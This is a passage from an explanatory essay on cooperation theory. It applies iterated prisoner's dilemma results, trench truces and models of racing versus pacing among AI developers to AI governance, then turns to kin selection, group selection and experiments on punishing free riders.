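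The sucker's payoff, S, matters for tit for tat, although it made no difference to GRIM. Raising S from 0 to 0.5 lifts the requirement from 0.67 to 0.8, because the alternating firm suffers less in the rounds when it is punished. So although low exposure, one of the five factors that favour cooperation, reassures a firm that is afraid of being cheated, it also makes tit for tat a weaker deterrent.

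### How cooperation starts among defectors

Constant defection is collectively stable whatever *w* is, because a lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with. Axelrod's solution is for cooperators to arrive in a small cluster and deal partly with one another. At *w* = 0.9, two constant defectors get 10 each. A tit for tat player gets 9 against a defector, having lost one point in the first round, and 30 against another tit for tat player. If a share *p* of its games are with its own kind, it does better than the defectors when

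30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

which means that *p* must be above 1/21, or just under 5%. At *w* = 0.5 the share has to be above 20%, and with the very long games of the second tournament about 0.2% is enough. Defectors cannot use the same method to take over a population of tit for tat players. If *w* is high enough to keep out a single defector, a cluster of them fails too, because they get even less from one another than from the tit for tat players.

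Two or three AI developers could form such a cluster by sharing safety findings only with firms that share theirs. The calculation assumes, though, that outsiders get nothing from the members' cooperation. That is roughly true when members share a confidential report about a fault, but if they slow down, outsiders benefit from the lower risk and also gain ground in the race.

### Errors and other strategies

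In Axelrod's tournaments, programs never made a move by mistake or misread an opponent's move. If one of two tit for tat players defects by mistake, they start punishing each other in alternate rounds, as happened with JOSS. In a long game with occasional mistakes, they average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose at random.

Generous tit for tat, which the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, avoids this by sometimes ignoring a defection. With the standard payoffs and very patient players, it can ignore up to a third of defections before a firm could gain points by cheating occasionally. At that limit, a firm that defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If it then goes back to cooperating, it has a two-thirds chance of being punished and losing 3 points, an average loss of 2 that cancels the gain.

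Nowak and Sigmund also proposed win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. When one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, get 1 point each, and return to cooperation. The strategy does badly against a constant defector, however, because it cooperates every other round. The defector averages 3 points a round, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation.

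Knight and colleagues tested how much errors matter by reversing 1% of moves in the second tournament. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program, in tenth place, finished ahead of tit for tat. They also ran a tournament without errors among 272 strategies, most of them devised since the 1980s. Strategies developed through automated training took most of the top places. These cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents, so niceness is not always the best policy when some players fail to retaliate.

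In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that when the future matters enough, some mixture of other strategies can invade any pure strategy, meaning one that does not choose at random. For example, a population of tit for tat players may keep producing a few suspicious players, who defect in the first round and then copy their opponent. At *w* = 0.9, tit for tat scores 23.7 against a suspicious player, because the two take turns punishing each other. Tit for two tats overlooks the opening defection and scores 27. It does as well as tit for tat against everyone else, so it spreads, and strategies like TESTER can then exploit it. Established cooperation can therefore be undone, despite Axelrod's ratchet, although this takes a particular combination of newcomers.

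William Press and Freeman Dyson found a different threat in 2012. A player can fix a relation between the two scores, for example by keeping its own average three times as far above 1 as its opponent's. The opponent's best reply to such extortion is to cooperate every time, which gives it 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. But two extortioners who meet get only 1 each, and an opponent that recognises the extortion can refuse to cooperate, though this lowers its own score too. When Knight and colleagues added Press and Dyson's type of strategy to Axelrod's field, a generous version came first and tit for tat fourth, while the other versions were scattered through the ranking.

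Larger groups are a more serious difficulty. Withdrawing cooperation in a two-player game hurts only the player who defected, but in a group that shares a public good it also hurts the members who cooperated. Suppose each firm cooperates only if all the others did so last time, and each keeps its word in 95% of rounds. Five firms will all keep their word 77% of the time, but fifty will do so only 8% of the time, so cooperation soon collapses. If the firms agree to overlook one defector, each has an incentive to be the one who defects. Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1988 that reciprocity becomes much harder to establish as groups grow.

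### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's main real-life example is the Western Front in the First World War, where soldiers on both sides often avoided killing each other between major battles. The account relies on a 1980 book by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who read diaries and letters from nearly all 57 British divisions. Battalions of about a thousand men faced each other for long periods across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. They left each other's ration parties alone, since either side could easily have shelled the other's supply road. German snipers fired at the wall of a cottage until they had cut a hole in it, which showed what they could do if provoked. Soldiers who broke the local rules could expect two or three shots back for each one they fired. Battalions rotated about every eight days, and the departing men explained the arrangement to their replacements.

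Generals on both sides wanted to stop the truces but could not easily tell whether a soldier was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had been on patrol. Axelrod argues that raids on enemy trenches ended the truces, because raids produced either prisoners or casualties, so soldiers could not fake them.

Scholars disagree about how far reciprocity explains these truces. The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova point to Ashworth's own estimate that truces held only about a quarter of the time. Breaches were common even where there was a truce. Ashworth explains the pattern largely by the difference between elite units, which seldom made truces, and ordinary ones. Axelrod's model does not address that difference. The soldiers also developed a sense of obligation. After one salvo a German soldier climbed up to apologise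 and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod accepts that such feelings helped to keep the peace and that the original theory did not include them.

Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, doubts that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire was immediately safer for them. They had no temptation to shoot, and their commanders had to push them into it. Gelman later noted in Good Authority that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in 1986. Axelrod would presumably reply that weakening the enemy made a unit safer in the next big battle, but he asserts this in a few lines of his book and offers no evidence that soldiers thought so. The truces are therefore weak evidence that reciprocity can overcome a strong temptation to defect. They are better evidence that enemies can work out shared rules without a formal agreement, and that such rules break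 down when an outsider can force one side to attack.

### What reciprocity would require of AI developers

The number of frontier developers is small enough for reciprocity, at least if the Chinese companies are few or stay outside the arrangement. In some kinds of cooperation, a firm can punish only the rival that defected. For example, a developer can stop sending safety reports to a rival that sends none back, while still exchanging them with everyone else. But if it speeds up because a rival has, it puts pressure on every other firm and adds to a danger that it shares. Tit for tat works best when the punishment does not make a disaster more likely, so withholding information about how to work faster would be a better response than abandoning safety tests.

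Firms would also need to see what their rivals are doing. Each tournament program received an accurate record of its opponent's last move, but a developer may not know how carefully a rival tested a model, and may mistake a delay caused by technical trouble for restraint. Such mistakes are a reason to forgive some apparent defections. Slow detection is harder to deal with. Under permanent retaliation, the required *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if a defection takes two rounds to detect, and to 0.84 if it takes four.

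Axelrod began the project believing that one should be slow to anger, but changed that view because of the tournament results. In a short essay adapted from the book, Axelrod argues that a player who ignores defections teaches the other side that defecting works, and that arms control agreements can last only if each side can detect violations before they add up to a decisive advantage. By this reasoning, AI developers would do better to make a prompt, limited response to a small breach, such as a missed safety report, than to wait for a large one.

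Finally, the firms must not be able to foresee a last round. Businesses behave differently when a relationship is about to end. Axelrod quotes an account of how even a manufacturer's best customers start refusing to pay their bills once it begins to fail. They no longer expect to need the manufacturer, so they claim that the goods were faulty or late.

A decisive prize in AI would have the same effect on firms that are doing well. At *w* = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 30 points. Suppose that in one round a firm can defect and win a prize V instead of the usual 5, after which its rivals defect for ever. The later rounds are then worth 9 to it, so it gains by defecting if V is more than 21. But a firm that has won outright may have nothing to fear from its rivals. If it still expects 3 points in each later round, those rounds are worth 27, and it gains by defecting if V is more than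 3. Its rivals can work this out too, so they have little reason to cooperate in the round before.

This backward reasoning fails if nobody knows which round will be decisive, but cooperation still depends on how likely the race is to end. A firm might give the next round a weight of 0.9 if it were sure to happen, but see a 30% chance that someone wins outright first. Its *w* would then be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is too low for tit for tat with the standard payoffs, even before counting the prize for winning.

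One remedy is for the firms to arrange a penalty in advance. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, discusses games in which players can offer hostages (valuables they lose if they break their word). A developer could deposit money or shares with a third party and forfeit them if it defected. To deter defection in the decisive round, the deposit would have to be worth at least as much as the developer stood to gain. If the prize is control of the whole market, that may be more than the firm owns.

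## Models in which rivals can watch each other and respond

Axelrod's programs faced the same payoffs in every round, but each advance in AI changes what developers earn and how much danger they are in. Developers can also watch each other and adjust their speed. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh have since modelled when firms would hold back without such an agreement.

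### The value of pacing and of racing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the institutions that oversee AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. A disaster that ends both firms' profits forever can happen only while the more advanced firm is past the threshold. The risk depends only on the leader's position, so a follower that races to catch up adds no danger.

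A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, where α is larger than β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, which means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they run no risk. With a discount rate of *r*, pacing for ever is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

for each unit of current profit. Racing brings faster growth, but disaster arrives at a rate λ, called the hazard. The chance of losing all future profits reduces their value just as a higher discount rate would, so racing for ever is worth

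1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises as the firms move further past the threshold, λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years. Racing then multiplies both firms' profits by about 2.7 each year, and pacing by about 1.6. The cutoff is 0.5, which corresponds to a 39% chance of disaster within a year, so two firms that cared only about profit would prefer joint racing to joint pacing even at a 30% annual chance of losing everything. The cutoff is this high because profits grow so fast. If racing raised profits by only 10% a year, the cutoff would be an annual risk of just under 5%. Firms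 that care only about profit therefore have the least reason to pace during a boom, unless they expect growth to slow soon.

### Three regions

Even when both firms would be better off pacing, each might still race. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies to find out which behaviour is stable. A firm that follows the racing strategy always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the threshold and then move along it. If they are slightly past it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that has fallen behind races to draw level, and the leader, expecting this, does whatever is best for itself, which may mean pausing immediately or racing a little further first.

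The pacing strategy is an equilibrium if and only if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. If it is worth less, either firm would do better by racing, which guarantees it at least the value of joint racing because its rival can do no more than race too, and a slower rival would leave it with higher profits.

The racing strategy has a higher cutoff. Suppose a firm on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By pacing, the leader can remove the danger until the rival catches up. Meanwhile its profits grow at *g*α − β, so pacing would be worth 1/(*r* + β − *g*α) if the lead lasted for ever. Racing is at least as good as this when

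λ ≤ (1 − *g*)α.

The cutoff contains α instead of α − β because the rival is not slowing down, so the leader gives up growth without being spared any competition. With the numbers above, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard (chance of disaster within a year) | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces while rival races | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (26%) | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Only racing |
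| 0.6 (45%) | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.333 | Both |
| 0.9 (59%) | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Both |
| 1.2 (70%) | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Only pacing |

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader with a small lead gets 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by pacing until its rival catches up and then racing. The loss from slowing down first is small, but enough to deter a firm that expects no response from its rival. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

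Firms can also support pacing by threatening to race for ever after any breach, as GRIM players do. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat does not change the lower cutoff. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible only if it is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Safety research therefore has a benefit beyond preventing accidents, but the model takes *g* as given, so it cannot show whether firms would pay for the research.

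The outcome also depends on where the firms start. If they are already past the threshold, they have to pause while safety catches up, still facing the risk from their existing systems. With a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms would wait up to about six weeks. If safety took longer to catch up, they would race on for ever, even though they would have paced if they had started level with it. Nobody knows how to locate such a threshold for real AI systems, so developers could agree with the argument and still disagree about whether it was too late.

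### Hidden progress

In the game so far, each firm sees its rival's capabilities immediately. Developers often use new AI models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model is hidden from the rival, earns no money and creates no risk. A firm can therefore stop pacing and race in secret for a time L. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)L. The rival can never close this gap, because both are now moving at full speed.

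With the same numbers, pacing survives a lag of up to about one month if the hazard is 0.6 and about seven months if it is 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, it survives any lag, because a firm would rather pace even if it could race undetected. These limits depend on how patient the firms are. A discount rate of 3 makes a profit one year away worth only 5% of the same profit today. At a rate of 1.5, the limits rise to about two and a half months and 17 months. The model cannot represent firms much more patient than this, because *r* must exceed α − β for the value of racing to be finite.

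Firms that want to pace can therefore gain by revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Revealing progress this way reduces the advantage of defecting alone, one of the five factors, without requiring a firm to release anything early.

Long pauses also become harder to enforce as the firms' stock of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival that is six months behind. At the start, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. If computing power doubles every six months, the rival would need only 5.7 months after two years of pause. The leader has less time to detect a breach and respond as the pause goes on, so it needs more monitoring. In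 Gan's example, both countries gain from the agreement for nearly 19 months, after which the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader can catch up even sooner, in 4.4 months at the outset, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's payoffs are for governments, but the catch-up calculation also applies to companies. Developers with similar amounts of computing power would have to monitor each other closely even in the first months of a pause.

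### When faster news makes restraint harder

Watching a rival may not prevent a race if news of its decisions arrives too late. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. If they see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, they stop in every equilibrium by the time the hazard reaches the rate at which a firm could raise its profit by advancing while its rival stood still. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing for ever also becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices.

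Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other is a type that will never stop. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped now has two opposite effects. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But if the firms have agreed to stop on the same date, it also makes cheating more attractive, because a firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

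In their example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, they race until disaster strikes. If it arrives faster, restraint becomes possible again because a firm is willing to go first. Cooperation is possible with so little trust only because the example makes a joint stop worth about eight times as much as endless racing. Even so, no amount of transparency is enough if each firm puts the chance below about 5%.

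This suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement that depends on everyone stopping at once. The result may not carry over to pacing, because real developers can restart after stopping, and a threat to restart might deter a firm from waiting to see what its rival does. It also rests on the assumption that stopping removes the danger. If existing systems stayed dangerous, higher risk could even prolong the race, because the firms would have less of a future to protect.

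These findings seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' result that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so knowing who is ahead only helps them judge whether cutting corners would win the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up in reply, which gives the rival a reason not to speed up in the first place.

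A close race is especially dangerous in Armstrong's model, because a tiny lead wins everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a tiny lead raises profits only slightly, so two tied firms can move along the threshold together. Visibility is therefore more likely to help if developers expect to keep competing for years, and more likely to harm if they expect one system to decide the contest. An evaluator could reduce the harm by reporting whether a developer had broken an agreed limit, without publishing how far ahead or behind it was.

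### How much faster three developers race

Fudenberg and Koh show when racing is stable, but they do not estimate how much it speeds up development. Gan tries to estimate this for three developers, in the model of prizes and shared hazard. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research in proportions that stay fixed throughout the race. The race begins with an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. More capable models and faster progress both raise the hazard, while accumulated safety knowledge lowers it. A month of delay therefore adds safety knowledge but also another month of exposure to the hazard.

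Suppose arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a developer because it gets its money sooner. Under a common rule all three arrive together, so this is the only gain from speed. They should accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

A developer that decides alone has more to gain from speed, because an earlier arrival improves its chance of taking the prize from its rivals. In Gan's main example this is worth another 2.5% a month. It also counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. It therefore accepts another month only if the hazard falls by at least

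3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%,

which is 33 times the requirement under the common rule. Gan calls this figure the developer's hurdle. Removing the contest, the hazard externality or both has these effects:

| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
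| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Ending the contest accounts for 63 of these points if it happens first, but only 27 if the developers already count all the hazard they cause. The average, 45 points, is about 65% of the total. The order matters because the externality triples every private gain from speed, including the gain from winning the contest, so removing either the externality or the contest slows the race a great deal.

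A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, and the developers might not accept a delay of more than four years. If the common rule could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, the best possible result would be a research share of 7.7% and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### Pledges, audits and open source

A single developer can achieve much less than the common rule. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. In the main example, a small cut by one developer has almost no effect on its rivals. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up in response, because one competitor's restraint would make the prize easier to win.

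Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail because each developer would gain by speeding up again. This result depends partly on the assumption that developers choose their research shares only once, so nobody can punish a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race can keep developers to an agreement. Gan acknowledges that strategies which respond to rivals could change the results. The case against voluntary pledges is therefore strongest where breaches are hard to detect.

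Gan makes a similar argument about the White House accord. The accord's audits do not limit speed, so each developer gains as much as before from arriving early. Safer development can even make the race faster, because it lowers the danger of moving quickly. If every developer raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the share spent on capability research would rise from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall to 54%, but a common rule with the same safety effort would cut it to 4%. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once developers had sped up.

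Audits might do more than this if they also revealed progress inside the companies. Gan does not model that effect, and notes that the accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results. If auditors told the other signatories when a developer was moving unusually fast, they would shorten the lag that makes secret racing profitable. Signatories would still need an agreed limit against which to compare their rivals' progress.

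If developers immediately released every capability finding as open source, they would remove the hazard externality as well as the contest. Each developer's research would raise the danger for everyone in the same proportion as it speeds up everyone's arrival, so each would face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole. The average research share would fall to 0.06%, as under the common rule, compared with 0.33% when only the contest disappears.

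### Where the numbers come from

Gan took several of the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies all come from one worked example in the proposals. The group, which publishes forecasts about AI, offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

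Gan also assumed the 50% research share. He chose the strength of the contest that would make three developers settle on 50%, rather than predicting the share from the value of the prize. At that share, another month of delay would lower the hazard by 8.25 percentage points. Impatience and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of those points, so Gan attributes the other 7.5 to the contest. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but provides no independent evidence that it is that strong.

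The contest matters less when the risk is lower. At a 25% risk instead of 75%, ending the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule if the hazard externality is still in place, but only 20% if that has already been corrected, so the externality matters more on average. At risks below about 12%, developers would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest, because each ignores most of the hazard it creates. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specific to a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous, but they are low enough to cast doubt on whether the contest is the main reason for the gap.

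The equilibrium also depends on the length of the race. If the race lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes 50% an equilibrium. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. Competition can still be intense in a short race. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed and shortens the race to 12 months, the developers put 95% of their computing power into capability research.

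Gan also leaves out the money that developers earn from customers during the race. Including it could make the modelled race slower, since computing power spent on research cannot serve customers, or faster, since customers pay more for better models. The 69-month figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that competition shortens the race. That finding still depends on safety research making delay worthwhile. If researchers learned nothing about safety in the extra months, developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

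## Altruism and egoism in humans

Most of these models assume that firms care only about profit. But people run the firms, and people often help others even when doing so leaves them worse off, including strangers they will never meet again. Researchers disagree about how this behaviour evolved and how generous its motives are. The answers affect how far staff and leaders might restrain a company that has no financial reason to stop.

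### Biological and psychological altruism

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's reproductive success, or fitness, and raises another's, whatever the motive. A sterile worker ant that feeds the queen's young is altruistic in this sense, although it presumably intends nothing. Psychological altruism means caring about another's good for its own sake.

Psychological and biological altruism can each occur without the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains. Someone who comforts a dying stranger out of kindness is psychologically altruistic but may not affect how many children anyone has. An uncle who gives up having children to raise a nephew, but only for the family's admiration, is a biological altruist with a selfish motive.

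Some writers have confused the evolutionary cause of a motive with the motive itself. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" encourages the same mistake, though Dawkins meant it as a metaphor. A gene spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it, and one such effect could be a parent's love for a child. The gene's success explains why the parent feels this love, but the parent still wants the child to be well and may know nothing about genes.

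### Kinship and reputation

Natural selection seems bound to remove biological altruism. A monkey that gives an alarm call warns its troop but draws the predator's attention to itself, so silent monkeys should leave more young. In 1964 William Hamilton, who later worked with Axelrod, showed that a gene for altruism can still spread if those who benefit tend to carry it too. According to Hamilton's rule, this happens when

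*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the altruist and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. The relatedness *r* is the chance that the two share a given gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Selection therefore favours an act that costs one offspring if it gives a sibling more than two extra offspring, or a cousin more than eight.

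Relatedness matters because it makes altruists likely to benefit other altruists. Hamilton later replaced *r* with a general correlation, which can also arise if altruists seek one another out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner's dilemma, played once, in which two altruists get 11 each, two selfish players get 5 each, and a selfish player who meets an altruist gets 20 and leaves the altruist with 0. If pairs form at random, the altruists die out. But suppose a fixed share of players always meet their own kind and the rest pair up at random. A few altruists can then spread if that share is above 45%, and they replace the selfish players completely if it is above 60%.

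Reputation can support help between people who are unrelated and will not meet again. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others. Suppose that helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, that everyone is equally often in a position to give and to receive, and that people help anyone they do not know to be selfish. Someone who helps gets 3 − 1 = 2 for each pair of encounters. If others know a selfish person's record with probability *q*, that person gets 3(1 − *q*). Helping is better if *q* is above one third, or in general if

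*q* > *c*/*b*.

A reputation therefore does little good if too few people know about it. It can also mislead, because someone who refuses to help a known cheat may look like a cheat to people who do not know why they refused.

### Selection between groups

Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that a tribe whose members sacrificed themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes. Altruism could then spread because altruistic groups did well, even if altruists did worse than their selfish neighbours. The geneticist George Price found an equation in the 1970s that separates these two effects. For groups of equal size it is

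*W̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*Wₖ*, *zₖ*) + E(*Wₖ* Δ*zₖ*).

Here *zₖ* is the share of altruists in group *k*, *Wₖ* is the average number of offspring its members have, a bar marks the average for the whole population, and Δ means the change over one generation. The first term on the right, the covariance, is positive if groups with more altruists have more offspring. The second term is the average change in the share of altruists within groups, with more weight on groups that grow faster. It is negative if altruists have fewer offspring than the selfish members of their own groups.

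In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 members each. Each member has one offspring, plus extra offspring equal to the fraction of altruists in the group. Altruists have 0.2 fewer offspring because of what they give up.

| | Altruists before | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per selfish member | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 78% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 17% |
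| Both together | 50% | 1.48 | 1.32 | 53% |

The share of altruists falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more altruists grows faster. In Price's equation, the first term, for differences between groups, is 0.072, and the second, for changes within them, is −0.032. Their sum, 0.04, divided by the average of 1.4 offspring, gives the overall rise of about three percentage points. If both groups had started with 50% altruists, the first term would have been zero and the share of altruists would have fallen.

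### The dispute over group selection

In the 1960s George Williams and John Maynard Smith persuaded most biologists that group selection is usually too weak to matter. A single selfish mutant in a group of altruists receives their help and gives none, so its descendants take over. Individuals reproduce much faster than groups split or die out, so the takeover is likely to finish before the group suffers for it. Migration further disadvantages altruists by making groups more alike. In the example, altruism would eventually disappear if the two groups stayed separate, since it declines in each. The gain lasts only if the members keep forming new groups that differ in their share of altruists.

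Since the 1990s David Sloan Wilson and others have defended a newer version, in which the groups can be small and short-lived. They argue that averaging over the whole population hides why altruism succeeds. In the table, altruists have fewer offspring than their neighbours in every group, and they have more on average only because most of them live in the better group.

Critics reply that this is kin selection under another name. In the example, the correlation between members of the same group is 0.36 (the variance between groups, 0.09, divided by the total variance, 0.25). The benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.2, so Hamilton's rule gives 0.36 > 0.2 and correctly predicts that altruism will spread. The two methods agree in most if not all cases, so much of the dispute is about which gives the better explanation.

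The argument resumed in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". More than a hundred biologists defended it. The philosopher Birch distinguishes two versions of the rule in *Hamilton's Rule and its Discontents*. The special version assumes that costs and benefits add up, an assumption that often fails when two animals achieve something together that neither could achieve alone. The general version avoids this assumption by defining cost and benefit statistically, from the results of selection. It holds much more widely, but critics object that it is little help in predicting what will happen next.

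Group selection faces fewer obstacles if groups differ in their customs rather than their genes. Groups with useful customs may win wars, attract migrants or be imitated by other groups, and customs can spread within a lifetime. Migration is also less likely to erase the differences between groups, because newcomers tend to adopt local customs and may be punished if they do not. But conformity preserves whatever custom is already common, so it cannot explain how a cooperative custom began among people who did not cooperate.

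### Paying to punish free riders

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested in a 2002 experiment whether people would pay to enforce cooperation among strangers. Players met anonymously in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens, worth real money, and decided how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so it produced 1.6 for the group but only 0.4 for the giver. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens, and if nobody gave anything, each kept 20. If one player gave nothing while the others gave everything, that player ended with 44 and the others with 24.

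They played six rounds like this and six in which they could fine one another after seeing what each had given. Each token spent on a fine took three from its target. The groups changed after every round, and nobody met the same person twice. Suppose the three contributors in the last example each spend two tokens fining the free rider. The free rider drops from 44 to 26, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. The contributors drop from 24 to 22, and if the free rider behaves better in future, only other people benefit, so someone who wanted only money would never punish.

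Many players did punish. The mathematician Sigmund reports in *Punish or perish* that without punishment, players initially gave slightly more than half their tokens, and contributions then declined. With punishment, they initially gave close to 60%, and contributions rose quickly towards 100%. Fehr and Gächter attributed the fines to anger at free riders. But enforcement was expensive, and average income was usually lower in the rounds with fines than in those without. Over a longer period enforcement could pay for itself, since once most people cooperate, the threat of a fine may be enough to keep them doing so.

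Fining free riders is itself a public good, so it is hard to explain why people do it. Someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others does as well as the punishers when everyone contributes, and better when there is a free rider to fine. Sigmund calls such people second-order exploiters. If they become common, too few punishers remain to deter free riders. Punishment is also hard to establish in the first place, because a few punishers among many free riders would constantly have to pay to fine them.

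Punishment costs less when it is combined with reputation. In another experiment that Sigmund describes, players alternated between the public goods game and rounds in which they could help one another. They could refuse to help a free rider at no cost to themselves. With this option, players spent less on fines and aimed them more at free riders, and the fines raised contributions by more.

### When people punish cooperators

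Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran almost the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. They used the same endowment, returns and fines, but kept each group together for ten rounds, so punishers could benefit if a free rider began contributing more. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for six of the cities.

| | Without fines | With fines |
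|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. Some players fined people who had given at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities players fined generous members as heavily as they fined free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower average contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90).

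Revenge explains part of this. Players did not know who had fined them but could guess it was a high contributor, and those who had just paid fines were more likely to fine contributors in the next round. Some may also have resented people who made them look stingy, or wanted to finish ahead of everyone else. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. These are correlations among a small number of student groups, so they cannot show that better courts would make people punish more fairly. But they are evidence against the idea that private punishment is a good substitute for law, since it worked best where the law was already strong.

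Punishment can also enforce harmful norms, so the usefulness of people's willingness to punish depends on the norm they are enforcing. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports a test of whether players would use fines to maintain a wasteful custom, in a version of the game where contributing was inefficient.

### Cross-cultural games and the misfiring hypothesis

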